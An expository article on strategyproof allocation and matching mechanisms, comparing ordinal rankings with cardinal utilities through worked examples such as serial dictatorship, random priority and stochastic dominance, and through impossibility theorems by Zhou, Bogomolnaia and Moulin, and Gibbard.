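# Strategyproof matching and allocation under cardinal utilities and under ordinal preferences

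## Strategyproof mechanisms and two ways to describe preferences

Matching and allocation theory studies how to distribute indivisible objects or places among people when nobody pays for what they receive. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) gives the examples of housing associations assigning apartments to tenants, education administrations matching teachers to schools, and municipalities filling daycare places. The organiser needs to know what people want, but people may have reason to misstate it. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns reported preferences into an allocation. It is *strategyproof*, or truthful, if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

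Researchers describe preferences in two ways. An ordinal preference ranks the objects without measuring how much better one is than the next. A cardinal utility assigns each object a number, and the relative differences between the numbers matter. Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2024), in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, trace the study of allocation by lottery to Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), who gave their agents cardinal utilities. Later work on mechanisms that use only rankings builds on *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, by Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001).

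### One object each

In the simplest model, there are as many objects as agents, and each agent receives exactly one object. Agents care only about their own object, and their rankings are strict, meaning that no agent is indifferent between two objects. A *profile* lists one ranking for every agent, and a mechanism *f* assigns the objects based on the reported profile.

We write fᵢ(R, S) for the object that agent i receives when she reports the ranking R and the other agents report S. The mechanism is strategyproof if, for all agents i, true rankings R, false rankings R′ and reports S, R ranks fᵢ(R, S) at least as high as fᵢ(R′, S). The condition covers every S, so a truthful agent needs no beliefs about what the others will report.

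Suppose three colleagues, Ann, Ben and Cleo, have to share out three offices, a, b and c. From best to worst, Ann ranks them a, b, c, Ben ranks them a, c, b, and Cleo ranks them b, a, c.

In a *serial dictatorship*, agents pick in a fixed order, and each takes her favourite of the remaining objects. If the order is Ann, Ben, Cleo, then Ann takes office a. Ben also wanted a, but he takes c, which he prefers to b. Cleo gets b, her favourite.

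Ben cannot do better by submitting a false list. Only Ann's choice affects which offices remain when his turn comes. The agents ahead of him never see his list, which is the reason *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) gives for this mechanism's incentive property. His list therefore selects one office from a menu he cannot change, and his true ranking selects the best one on it. The same argument applies to Ann, whose menu contains all three offices, and to Cleo, whose menu contains one. It also applies whether the agents choose in person or give their lists to a clerk who chooses for them.

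*Random priority*, also called random serial dictatorship, draws the order at random, with all orders equally likely, and then runs the serial dictatorship for that order. Basteck notes that Amsterdam assigns pupils to secondary schools this way, using lists the pupils submit in advance. The table lists the six possible orders of the three colleagues. Its last column shows what Ann would get if she falsely ranked b first and a second.

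| Order | Left for Ann | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Ann if she puts b first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cleo | a, b, c | a | c | b | b |
| Ann, Cleo, Ben | a, b, c | a | c | b | b |
| Ben, Ann, Cleo | b, c | b | a | c | b |
| Ben, Cleo, Ann | c | c | a | b | c |
| Cleo, Ann, Ben | a, c | a | c | b | a |
| Cleo, Ben, Ann | c | c | a | b | c |

If Ann is truthful, she gets a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/3. Ben gets a or c with probability 1/2 each, and Cleo gets b with probability 5/6 and c with probability 1/6. If Ann lies, she loses office a in the first two rows and gains nothing in the other four. No other lie could get her a better object than the truth, because in every row a truthful list gets her the best object available to her, and her list does not affect which objects are available. She would therefore have no reason to lie even if she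 knew the order beforehand.

The argument needs the draw to be independent of the reports. If people with unpopular favourites had a better chance of an early turn, an agent might gain by falsely reporting an unpopular favourite. Any lottery over strategyproof deterministic mechanisms is strategyproof as long as the reports do not influence its odds. The converse is false, since Basteck cites a 2015 result by Pycia and Ünver that the set of strategyproof random mechanisms is strictly larger than the set of such lotteries. Hosseini and Larson (2015) therefore claim too much in *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems* when they also assert that every strategyproof random mechanism is such a lottery.

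### Comparing lotteries

Random priority gives each agent a lottery over objects, and we cannot always infer from her ranking of the objects which of two lotteries she prefers. If Ann ranks the offices a, b, c and is offered b for certain in place of her lottery, her ranking is consistent with either accepting or refusing.

Cardinal utilities determine Ann's choice. In the standard model, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, each object has a utility u, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. If Ann's utilities for a, b and c are 10, 8 and 0, her lottery is worth 10/2 + 8/6 + 0/3, or about 6.3. This is less than 8, so she accepts b. If her utilities are 10, 2 and 0, the lottery is worth about 5.3, which is more than 2, so she refuses b.

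These numbers are unique only up to scale and shift. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 3 and then add 7, the expected utility of every lottery also triples and then rises by 7, since probabilities sum to one, so her ranking of lotteries does not change. Rescaling and shifting are the only changes that preserve this ranking, because once we choose numbers for her best and worst objects, a and c, her preferences determine the number for b. If Ann is indifferent between b for certain and a lottery that yields a with probability t and c otherwise, then u(b) = t·u(a) + (1 − t)·u(c). With the utilities 10, 8 and 0, t is 0.8. The step from c to b is then four times as large for Ann as the step from b to a, whichever scale we choose, but we cannot say that she values a more than Ben does without a further convention for comparing their utilities.

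Some lotteries can be compared using only a ranking of the objects, without utility numbers. A lottery p *stochastically dominates* a lottery q if, for every object, p gives at least as high a chance as q of getting that object or a better one. Ann's truthful lottery dominates the one she gets by lying, because truth-telling gives her a 1/2 chance of a, compared with 1/6 if she lies, and her chance of getting a or b is 2/3 in both.

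Dominance of this kind is equivalent to agreement among all the utilities that fit the ranking: p dominates q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q for every such utility. To see why, number the objects 1 to m from best to worst, and let pₖ and uₖ be the probability and the utility of object k. Write Pₖ = p₁ + … + pₖ for the chance of object k or better. Each pₖ is the difference between Pₖ and the sum before it, so we can regroup the expected utility p₁u₁ + … + pₘuₘ as

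P₁(u₁ − u₂) + P₂(u₂ − u₃) + … + Pₘ₋₁(uₘ₋₁ − uₘ) + uₘ.

The last term has no probability in front of it because Pₘ = 1. Doing the same for q and subtracting gives

EU(p) − EU(q) = (P₁ − Q₁)(u₁ − u₂) + … + (Pₘ₋₁ − Qₘ₋₁)(uₘ₋₁ − uₘ).

A utility fits the ranking exactly when all the gaps uₖ − uₖ₊₁ are positive. If p dominates q, every Pₖ − Qₖ is zero or more, so no term is negative and p has at least as high an expected utility as q. If p does not dominate q, then Pₖ < Qₖ for some k. For a utility with a gap of 1 just below object k and a small enough positive gap everywhere else, the negative term at k outweighs all the others combined, so q has the higher expected utility.

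Some papers, including *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026), define the relation by the second half of the equivalence. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) offers that half as an explanation of why the relation is so common in economics: an upward shift in this sense is good for everyone who prefers more to less and maximises expected utility.

Dominance leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked. Between Ann's lottery and getting b for certain, the formula gives a difference of (1/2)(u(a) − u(b)) − (1/3)(u(b) − u(c)), which can be positive or negative. Ann prefers getting b for certain whenever u(b) is more than 60% of the way from u(c) to u(a). An organiser who has only her ranking cannot know whether it is. Organisers often collect only rankings, partly because people may have difficulty stating their preferences over all lotteries, as Heo and colleagues remark.

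### Several objects each

Heirs who divide an estate, or researchers who share out equipment, usually receive more than one object, so the relevant preferences are over bundles. An ordinal preference over bundles ranks every set of objects an agent might receive. This ranking is much longer than a ranking of single objects, since ten objects make 1,024 bundles, including the empty one.

Without some assumption, we cannot infer anything about how someone ranks bundles from how they rank objects. For example, someone may prefer a book to a right-hand glove and still prefer a pair of gloves to the book with the left-hand glove. The usual assumption, which this example violates, is that preferences are *responsive*, meaning that replacing an object in a bundle with a better one always improves the bundle, whatever else is in it. We also assume that adding an object always improves a bundle.

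Suppose an agent has responsive preferences and ranks a above b above c. Her best bundle is {a, b, c}, followed by {a, b}, then {a, c}. Her three worst bundles are, in descending order, {b}, {c} and the empty bundle. The bundles {a} and {b, c} fall in between, and her ranking of the objects does not determine which of them she prefers. The eight bundles form 28 pairs, and this is the only pair whose order is undetermined. With four objects there are more such pairs, and some consist of bundles of equal size, such as {a, d} and {b, c}.

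*Additive utility* closes the gap by valuing a bundle at the sum of the values of its objects. If a, b and c have values 5, 4 and 3, the agent prefers {b, c}, worth 7, to {a}. If the values are 9, 4 and 3, the agent prefers {a}. However, adding a constant to every value can now change preferences. Adding 5 to each value in the second case raises {b, c} to 17 but {a} only to 14, which reverses the preference. When bundles differ in size, zero must therefore represent the value of receiving nothing, and only the scale can be chosen freely.

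A *lexicographic preference* extends a ranking of objects to a ranking of bundles. To compare two bundles, the agent finds the best object that is in only one of them and prefers the bundle that has it. An agent who ranks a first therefore prefers {a} to {b, c}, and to any other bundle without a. An additive utility in which each object is worth twice the next one down ranks bundles the same way. For example, if a, b and c have values 4, 2 and 1, a is worth more than b and c together.

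If neither assumption is available, one can still ask which comparisons hold for every additive utility that fits the ranking. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013), in *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*, proved that three conditions are equivalent: the first bundle is at least as good as the second for every such utility; at each point in the ranking, the first bundle contains at least as many objects from that point upwards as the second; and each object in the second bundle can be paired with a different object in the first that is at least as good. Neither of the bundles {a} and {b, c} meets these conditions against the other, because a can be paired with only one of b and c, and neither b nor c is as good as a.

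The second test is stochastic dominance with counts in place of probabilities. The summation above still applies, except that the totals of two bundles can differ, so the value of the worst object no longer cancels. The result therefore requires nonnegative values.

Serial dictatorship extends easily to this setting. *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (Babaioff and Manaker Morag, 2024) defines a *serial-quota mechanism*, in which agents take turns in a fixed order and each picks her quota, a fixed number of the remaining goods. Her menu is every bundle of that size she can form from what is left. Her report doesn't affect this menu, so reporting truthfully is best for her, as in serial dictatorship. If she reports only a ranking of goods, the mechanism gives her the highest-ranked remaining ones up to her quota, which is her best bundle if her preferences are responsive.

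Letting people take turns, one object at a time, destroys the incentive to pick honestly, though it may seem fairer. Suppose Ann and Ben alternate over four objects, with Ann first. She ranks them a, b, c, d and he ranks them b, c, d, a. If both pick honestly, Ann takes a, Ben takes b, and she ends up with {a, c}. If she starts with b instead, Ben takes c and she can still get a, because Ben likes it least. She then has {a, b}, which is better for her under any responsive preference. Hosseini and Larson report that participants manipulate such procedures heavily in practice, including the draft mechanism that some organisers use to allocate courses and players.

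### Efficiency, fairness and other conditions

Strategyproofness alone is easy to achieve. A mechanism that gives Ann office c, Ben office b and Cleo office a, whatever they report, is strategyproof but undesirable because it ignores their preferences. Theorems in this field therefore combine strategyproofness with other conditions, four of which recur throughout.

An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no other allocation makes one agent better off without making another worse off. The fixed allocation just described is not efficient, because Ben and Cleo would both gain by exchanging offices. Of the six ways to assign the three offices, only the three in the table are efficient. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) restates the known result that an assignment of one object each is efficient if and only if some serial dictatorship produces it. In an efficient assignment, at least one agent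 must hold her favourite object, because otherwise some group of agents could trade in a circle and all gain. We can construct the dictatorship's order by putting that agent first, removing her and her object, and repeating the step with the rest. Every assignment that random priority can produce is therefore efficient, although the lottery as a whole need not be. With lotteries, both efficiency and strategyproofness have several versions.

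A mechanism is *non-bossy* if an agent cannot change what others get without changing what she herself gets. Hosseini and Larson give an example of a bossy mechanism with three agents and four objects. The first agent takes two objects, and the other two agents then take one each. The second agent goes next if the first agent's list reads a, b, c, d, and the third agent goes next otherwise. By swapping a and b on her list, the first agent keeps the same two objects but reverses the order of the other two agents. She gains nothing by doing this, so the mechanism is still strategyproof. Non-bossiness is less obviously appealing than efficiency, and it is mainly useful for making proofs tractable.

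A mechanism is *neutral* if renaming the objects renames the outcome and changes nothing else. Serial dictatorship is neutral, but a rule that always gives Ann office c is not. Svensson (1999) proved that when each agent receives one object, a mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. The theorem does not hold without non-bossiness. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) points to a mechanism in Svensson's article that is strategyproof, neutral and efficient, but is bossy and is not a serial dictatorship.

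*Equal treatment of equals* requires that agents with the same reported preferences get the same lottery. No serial dictatorship satisfies it, because if Ann and Ben submit identical lists, the one who picks earlier gets the better office. Random priority satisfies it, because each order with Ann ahead of Ben is as likely as the same order with the two swapped.

This last condition depends on how we describe preferences. When agents report only rankings, any two with the same ranking are equals. When they report utilities, Basteck observes, two agents are equals only if their utilities coincide, so a mechanism may treat agents with the same ranking differently because one cares more about her first choice. The condition is therefore weaker with utilities, and more mechanisms satisfy it.

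Efficiency can also depend on how preferences are described. Suppose one agent picks a single object, a, and a second agent takes the remaining two, b and c. If the first agent's preferences are lexicographic, she would never exchange {a} for {b, c}, so the allocation is efficient. If her values are additive, both agents may want that exchange, in which case the allocation is inefficient even though the rankings of objects are the same.

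When each agent gets one object for certain, her ranking is enough to compare her outcomes, so the choice between rankings and utilities has little effect on what counts as a gain. With lotteries and bundles the choice matters a great deal, and economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about strategyproof mechanisms under each description. This raises the question of which theorems hold under both descriptions and which under only one. Some of the theorems show that no strategyproof mechanism can have certain other properties. It is not obvious in advance whether changing from rankings to utilities makes such an impossibility stronger or weaker, because the change affects both the information a mechanism can use and what the conditions it must meet require.

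## How the preference model makes a theorem stronger or weaker

The choice between rankings and utilities changes what agents report and what strategyproof, efficient and fair mean. It can also change a theorem's *domain*, the set of preferences that agents may have. Papers that call their model cardinal often differ from papers that call it ordinal in all of these ways at once.

Zhou (1990) and Bogomolnaia and Moulin both proved that no mechanism for allocating single objects by lottery is strategyproof, efficient and fair, but they defined these properties differently. In Zhou's model, as restated in Anno's *Note on Gale's conjecture in one-sided matching problems* (2024), agents report utilities, possibly with ties, and evaluate lotteries by expected utility. Fairness requires that two agents with the same utilities get the same expected utility. In Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem, as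 restated in Mennle and Seuken's *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (2016), agents report strict rankings, and stochastic dominance defines both strategyproofness and efficiency. Fairness requires that two agents with the same ranking get the same lottery. Zhou's theorem holds for three or more agents, and Bogomolnaia and Moulin's for four or more.

Anno (2023), in *Efficient and Strategy-proof Cardinal Rules on a Restricted Domain*, remarks that one cannot compare ordinal and cardinal axioms directly. We can compare them indirectly by converting a mechanism of one kind into the other and checking which conditions still hold.

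### Comparing the strength of theorems

An impossibility theorem states that no mechanism on a given domain satisfies certain conditions. The theorem is stronger if the domain is smaller or the conditions are weaker. An impossibility on a small domain implies one on any domain that contains it, because a mechanism that satisfies the conditions on the larger domain still satisfies them when restricted to the smaller one. The restriction gives agents no new ways to lie, so the mechanism remains strategyproof, and its outcomes at the remaining profiles are as efficient and fair as before.

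Other authors have strengthened both theorems by weakening a condition in each. Mennle and Seuken had earlier split strategyproofness into three requirements for when an agent swaps two neighbouring objects on her list. The swap must not change her chances of the objects above the pair, it must not change her chances of the objects below it, and if it changes her lottery at all, it must raise her chance of the object she moved up and lower her chance of the other. They showed that Bogomolnaia and Moulin's impossibility holds without the third requirement. Anno weakened Zhou's fairness condition so that it applies only to groups of agents who all value the same single object and nothing else.

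The same rule relates allocation to voting. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) treats every possible assignment as an alternative in a vote. With three offices there are six alternatives, and Ann is indifferent between any two that give her the same office. Allocation therefore corresponds to a small domain of voting preferences, so an impossibility for allocation implies one for voting, but an impossibility for voting may not hold for allocation.

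This reasoning requires every condition to still hold after we discard profiles. A condition on what happens at every profile will still hold, but a condition that something happens at some profile may not. For example, voting theorists often require that each alternative wins at some profile, and an alternative might win only at profiles we discard. Sanver (2007), in *A characterization of superdictatorial domains for strategy-proof social choice functions*, considers domains on which every strategyproof voting rule with this property is a dictatorship. Some of these domains are part of a larger domain that also admits non-dictatorial strategyproof rules with this property. Sanver proved that a domain has no such larger domain if and only if every alternative comes first in some ranking in the original domain.

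Characterizations are harder to transfer between preference domains. A characterization states that the mechanisms satisfying certain conditions are exactly the members of some class. Agents have fewer possible misreports on a smaller domain, so mechanisms outside the class may also satisfy the conditions, while members of the class may no longer be strategyproof on a larger domain.

*Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) recalls two voting results that illustrate how the allowed preferences affect a theorem. If voters may have any ranking, only dictatorships are strategyproof, apart from rules that restrict the possible winners. If preferences are single-peaked, a strategyproof rule can use every voter's favourite. Suppose three colleagues choose a temperature for a shared office, and each has an ideal and likes temperatures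 less the further they are from it. Choosing the median reported ideal is strategyproof, because someone whose ideal is above the median can only lower the median by misreporting, and someone whose ideal is below it can only raise it. If we allow all rankings, the median rule is manipulable. With reports of 18, 21 and 24 degrees, the outcome is 21, and a colleague who likes 24 best, 18 second and 21 least can get 18 by reporting it.

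### Conditions that imply one another

Truthfulness has several versions when agents compare lotteries. A mechanism is *SD-strategyproof*, where SD stands for stochastic dominance, if the lottery an agent gets by telling the truth dominates every lottery she could get by lying. It is *weakly SD-strategyproof* if no lie gets her a different lottery that dominates the truthful one. Strategyproofness for a given utility is between these two in strength. For this version, we choose one utility function for each ranking and require that telling the truth maximises expected utility under that function.

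The versions differ when neither lottery dominates the other. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) gives the example of an agent who prefers a to b and b to c, and compares an equal chance of all three with b for certain. Suppose telling the truth gets her the equal chance and lying gets her b. Whether she gains by lying depends on the intensity of her preferences, as in Ann's earlier choice between a lottery and b. With utilities of 10, 8 and 0 she gains, so the mechanism is not SD-strategyproof. With utilities of 10, 2 and 0 she loses, so this lie does not violate weak SD-strategyproofness.

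Envy-freeness has the same three versions, except that each agent compares her lottery with another agent's instead of with the one she would get by lying. A random assignment is SD-envy-free if each agent's lottery dominates everyone else's, and weakly SD-envy-free if nobody else has a different lottery that dominates hers.

A random assignment is *ex-ante efficient* if no other random assignment raises one agent's expected utility without lowering another's. It is *SD-efficient* if no other gives every agent a lottery that dominates her current one. It is *ex-post efficient* if some lottery over Pareto-efficient assignments produces it. The table lists the implications for strict preferences.

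| Stronger condition | Weaker condition | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante efficient | SD-efficient | If another random assignment gave everyone a dominating lottery, nobody's expected utility would fall, and it would rise for anyone whose lottery changed. |
| SD-efficient | Ex-post efficient | If the lottery included an inefficient assignment, replacing it with one that improves on it would give everyone a dominating lottery. |
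| SD-strategyproof | Strategyproof for a given utility | A dominating lottery has at least as high an expected utility under every utility that fits the ranking. |
| Strategyproof for a given utility | Weakly SD-strategyproof | If a lie brought a different, dominating lottery, it would raise expected utility under every utility that fits, including the given one. |
| SD-envy-free | Envy-free for a given utility | As for SD-strategyproofness, with another agent's lottery in place of the lie's. |
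| Envy-free for a given utility | Weakly SD-envy-free | As for strategyproofness for a given utility, with the same replacement. |

The efficiency implications do not hold in reverse. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cleo all prefer office a to b and b to c. Their chances of getting a add up to 1, and their chances of getting a or b add up to 2, so nobody can gain in the sense of stochastic dominance unless someone else loses. Every random assignment is therefore SD-efficient, including the one that gives everyone an equal chance of each office. Now let Ann's utilities for a, b and c be 10, 9 and 0, and let Ben's and Cleo's be 10, 1 and 0. Equal chances are worth about 6.3 to Ann and 3.7 to each of the others. If Ann takes b and the other two toss a coin for a, she gets 9 and they each get 5 in expectation. Heo and colleagues use a similar example.

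Mennle and Seuken note that SD-efficiency and ex-post efficiency coincide with up to three agents. An example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin shows that they can differ with four. Suppose that Ann and Ben rank a, b, c, d, and Cleo and Dan rank b, a, d, c. Under random priority, the first two to pick take a and b. Ann gets b only if Ben picks first and she picks second, which has probability 1/12. By similar reasoning, she gets d with probability 1/12, so she gets a and c with probability 5/12 each. All four would prefer an assignment that gives Ann and Ben each a probability of 1/2 of getting a and 1/2 of getting c, and gives Cleo and Dan each a probability of 1/2 of getting b and 1/2 of getting d.

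A typical ordinal theorem uses stochastic dominance, which gives the strongest version of truthfulness in the table but a weaker version of efficiency than expected utility does. SD-strategyproofness ensures that an agent can't gain by lying under any utility that fits the agent's ranking. SD-efficiency requires only that the assignment be ex-ante efficient for some profile of utilities that fits the rankings. Heo and colleagues credit this result to McLennan (2002) and propose a stricter condition, *unambiguous efficiency*, which requires ex-ante efficiency for every such profile.

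The proofs in the table use strict preferences to conclude that a lottery is strictly better than any different lottery it dominates. This can fail if utilities have ties that are missing from the ranking. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025) allows such ties, so an agent who ranks a above b may value them equally. Suppose Ann ranks office a above office b, Ben ranks b above a, and both value each office at 5. Giving b to Ann and a to Ben is then ex-ante efficient but not SD-efficient. If the rankings include the ties, the implications hold again, provided that we count only strict improvements and not all differences between lotteries. Strictness also matters for fairness. If two agents have the same strict ranking, SD-envy-freeness requires each one's lottery to dominate the other's, so the lotteries are equal. With ties, the agents may get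 different chances of objects that they like equally.

Allowing ties also enlarges the domain of preferences, which can make conditions incompatible. In voting with strict rankings, drawing a voter at random and choosing her favourite is SD-strategyproof and SD-efficient, and treats voters and alternatives symmetrically. Brandl and colleagues proved that if voters may be indifferent, no rule with this symmetry is both SD-efficient and even weakly SD-strategyproof when there are at least four voters and at least four alternatives.

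### Converting mechanisms

An ordinal mechanism f becomes a cardinal mechanism g if we ignore intensities. Let r(u) be the ranking that a utility function u induces, and define

g(u₁, …, uₙ) = f(r(u₁), …, r(uₙ)).

In the opposite direction, Brandl and colleagues choose one utility function v(R) for each ranking R and run the cardinal mechanism as if the agents had reported those functions:

f(R₁, …, Rₙ) = g(v(R₁), …, v(Rₙ)).

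The next table shows what happens to each condition when preferences are strict.

| Condition | Ordinal to cardinal | Cardinal to ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | SD-strategyproof becomes strategyproof; weakly SD-strategyproof may not | Strategyproof becomes weakly SD-strategyproof |
| Efficiency | SD-efficient may not become ex-ante efficient | Ex-ante efficient becomes SD-efficient |
| Envy-freeness | SD-envy-free becomes envy-free | Envy-free becomes weakly SD-envy-free |
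| Equal treatment (same lottery) | Survives | Survives if v is the same for all agents |
| Neutrality | Survives | Survives if v depends only on positions in the ranking |
| Non-bossiness | Survives | Survives |

Truthfulness in the last column follows from the strategyproofness of the cardinal mechanism. If an agent with ranking R reports R′, the cardinal mechanism receives v(R′) instead of v(R), which does not raise her expected utility under v(R). The new mechanism is therefore strategyproof for a given utility, and hence weakly SD-strategyproof. One way to preserve neutrality is to set each object's utility to the number of objects ranked below it.

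The conversion preserves equal treatment if this means that agents with the same utilities get the same lottery. As Brandl and colleagues point out, Zhou's theorem assumes less, because it requires only that such agents get the same expected utility. Under this weaker condition, two agents with the same ranking may get different lotteries after the conversion that are equally good under v but not under other utilities.

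An example adapted from Ehlers and colleagues shows how the conversion can lose SD-strategyproofness. Lottery L gives a, b and c with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and lottery M gives them with probabilities 0, 3/4 and 1/4. Ann reports her utilities and gets whichever lottery has the higher expected utility under those utilities. Ben and Cleo split the remaining probabilities equally. This cardinal mechanism is strategyproof because Ann gets the lottery she prefers by reporting truthfully, and Ben's and Cleo's reports have no effect.

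Now let v assign utilities of 10, 2 and 0 to the first, second and third object in any ranking. If Ann reports the ranking a, b, c, the mechanism gives her L, which is worth 3 under v, while M is worth 1.5. If she reports b, a, c, she gets M. Suppose that her true utilities for a, b and c are 10, 8 and 0. She then gets L, worth 4.5 to her, if she reports truthfully, and M, worth 6, if she ranks b first. The converted mechanism is only weakly SD-strategyproof. Letting v assign 10, 8 and 0 instead does not make it SD-strategyproof. Ann then gets M if she reports a, b, c, and if her true utilities are 10, 2 and 0, she gains by reporting a, c, b and getting L.

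These conversions show when an ordinal impossibility implies a cardinal one. Suppose an ordinal theorem proves that no mechanism is SD-efficient, weakly SD-strategyproof and fair, and that the conversion preserves this kind of fairness. Then no cardinal mechanism can be ex-ante efficient, strategyproof and fair, because converting such a mechanism would produce one that the theorem excludes. Brandl and colleagues use this argument to extend their voting theorem to rules based on reported utilities.

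The argument fails if the ordinal theorem requires full SD-strategyproofness, as Bogomolnaia and Moulin's does, because the converted mechanism may be only weakly SD-strategyproof. Their theorem would be false for strict preferences over single objects if it required only weak SD-strategyproofness. Their probabilistic serial mechanism, in which agents accumulate shares of their favourite remaining objects at equal speed, is a counterexample because it is SD-efficient and weakly SD-strategyproof and treats equals equally.

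A cardinal impossibility need not imply an ordinal one either, because an SD-efficient mechanism may not be ex-ante efficient when we convert it into a cardinal mechanism. Anno studied an extreme case in which all agents are known to share the same strict ranking and differ only in intensity. With three or more agents and an equal number of objects, no cardinal mechanism is strategyproof, ex-ante efficient and envy-free. The impossibility remains if we replace envy-freeness with the requirement that every agent be at least as well off as with an equal chance of each object. In the ordinal version, each agent has only one possible report, and giving everyone equal chances is SD-strategyproof, SD-efficient and SD-envy-free. Therefore, no ordinal theorem on this domain could imply Anno's result.

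### Whether more possible lies make truthfulness harder

People often claim that asking agents for utilities can only make truthfulness harder to achieve, because agents who could already misreport their ranking can now also misreport the strength of their preferences. Ehlers and colleagues describe a related casual argument, that mechanisms using more information about preferences are easier to manipulate.

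The claim is correct if the ordinal model assumes one known utility function for each ranking. Suppose everyone values her first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, so her ranking determines her utilities. If we then allow all other utilities, we add both new true preferences and new possible misreports. Restricting a strategyproof mechanism to the smaller domain keeps it strategyproof, but some strategyproof mechanisms on the smaller domain have no strategyproof extension to the larger one. This is why impossibilities that need only weak SD-strategyproofness carry over to cardinal mechanisms.

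Most ordinal theorems about lotteries do not make this assumption. Agents who report only rankings still have intensities, and SD-strategyproofness requires truth-telling to be best whatever those intensities are. The possible true preferences are then the same whether agents report rankings or utilities. Any SD-strategyproof ordinal mechanism can be turned into a strategyproof cardinal one that asks for utilities but uses only the rankings they imply, so lying about intensities has no effect. Asking for utilities therefore keeps all of these mechanisms and adds others, such as the menu with lotteries L and M, which is strategyproof but not ordinal.

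The claim is incomplete because reporting utilities gives agents more possible truthful reports as well as more possible lies. If Ann can report only a ranking and does so truthfully, she gets the same lottery whether b is worth 8 or 2 to her. For the mechanism to be strategyproof, that lottery must be at least as good for her in both cases as any she could get by lying. If she reports utilities, the mechanism can give her a different lottery in each case.

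The preference model also changes the other conditions in a theorem. With three agents, random priority is SD-strategyproof and SD-efficient and treats equals equally, yet by Zhou's theorem no cardinal mechanism satisfies the corresponding conditions. Random priority remains strategyproof when agents report utilities, because it uses only their rankings, but it fails ex-ante efficiency, which is stronger than SD-efficiency. Equal treatment of equals is weaker under cardinal utilities, because fewer pairs of agents count as equals when intensities matter.

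Ignoring intensities can reduce welfare even when truthfulness does not require it. *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (2019) considers n − 1 agents with the same ranking, so an ordinal mechanism cannot tell them apart by their reports. At least one of them gets the top object with probability at most 1/(n − 1), and this may be the agent who would gain most from it.

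## The view that truthful mechanisms cannot use intensities

If truthful mechanisms had to ignore the strength of preferences, it would matter little whether an organiser asked for utilities or rankings, because only the ranking could be used. When each agent gets one object for certain, a short argument nearly proves that truthful mechanisms must ignore strength. When agents get lotteries, the known proofs need extra assumptions. The most disputable is that small changes in reported utilities have small effects.

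### Objects assigned for certain

Suppose Ben's and Cleo's reports are fixed, and Ann gets one office if she reports utilities of 10, 8 and 0 for a, b and c, but a different office if she reports 10, 2 and 0. Both reports imply the ranking a, b, c, so Ann prefers the same one of these two offices whichever report is true. If the true report gets her the worse office, she gains by making the other report. A strategyproof mechanism must therefore give her the same office for both. Ehlers and colleagues state this imitation argument in a footnote, as the easy case of a harder question.

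The argument rules out choosing the assignment with the highest total of reported utilities. Suppose Ann and Ben each get one of two offices, a and b. Office a is worth 10 to each of them, while b is worth 8 to Ann and 5 to Ben. The total is 18 if Ann takes b and 15 if she takes a, so she gets b. If she claims that b is worth only 2 to her, the totals become 12 and 15, and she gets a.

The two utility functions must rank all of the agent's possible outcomes the same way, without ties. If Ann likes a and b equally, a mechanism can choose between them according to how much she dislikes c, and she has no reason to lie. When agents can receive several objects, two agents may rank the individual objects the same way but rank the bundles {a} and {b, c} differently. A mechanism can therefore let an agent choose between these bundles, unless further conditions rule this out, as the conditions that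 characterize serial-quota mechanisms do.

The argument also covers only Ann's own office. A strategyproof and efficient mechanism can still use her intensities to decide what the others get. Suppose that Ann always picks first, and that Ben picks second if the gap she reports between her two best offices is larger than the gap between her second and third. Otherwise Cleo picks second. If all three rank the offices a, b, c, Ann takes a and whoever picks second takes b. Ben gets b when Ann reports utilities of 10, 2 and 0, and Cleo gets b when Ann reports 10, 8 and 0. Ann gets a in both cases, and Ben and Cleo cannot influence the order, so nobody can gain by lying. Every outcome is also efficient, because some serial dictatorship produces it.

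This mechanism is bossy, and the imitation argument needs non-bossiness to show that a mechanism is ordinal. If two profiles of utilities have the same rankings, we can turn one into the other by changing one agent's report at a time. At each step, the agent whose report changes keeps her office by the imitation argument, and everyone else then keeps theirs by non-bossiness. A deterministic mechanism for single objects that is strategyproof and non-bossy is therefore ordinal. Svensson's theorem then extends to agents who report utilities, so such a mechanism is a serial dictatorship if it is also neutral. Voting does not need the extra condition because everyone gets the same outcome, so a voter who cannot change her own outcome cannot change anyone else's.

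### Random dictatorship in voting

The imitation argument fails for lotteries because agents with the same ranking can prefer different lotteries. Voting theorists nevertheless proved that truthful rules can make very little use of intensities.

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that take a strict ranking of the alternatives from each voter and return a lottery. He proved that when voters may submit any strict ranking, every SD-strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules of two kinds. A *unilateral* rule depends on only one voter's ballot, and a *duple* rule always elects one of two fixed alternatives. For example, drawing a ballot at random and electing its first choice is a lottery over unilateral rules. Drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them is a lottery over duple rules.

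If the rule must also be ex-post efficient and there are at least three alternatives, only *random dictatorship* remains. It draws a voter, using fixed probabilities that need not be equal, and elects her favourite. Gibbard credits this corollary of the theorem to Hugo Sonnenschein. Efficiency excludes duple rules because all the voters might prefer some third alternative to both members of the pair. For a unilateral rule, suppose the voter who controls it ranks x above y. If everyone else does too, efficiency requires y to have probability zero. The rule ignores everyone else's ballots, so y also has probability zero when they disagree with her. She therefore always gets her favourite.

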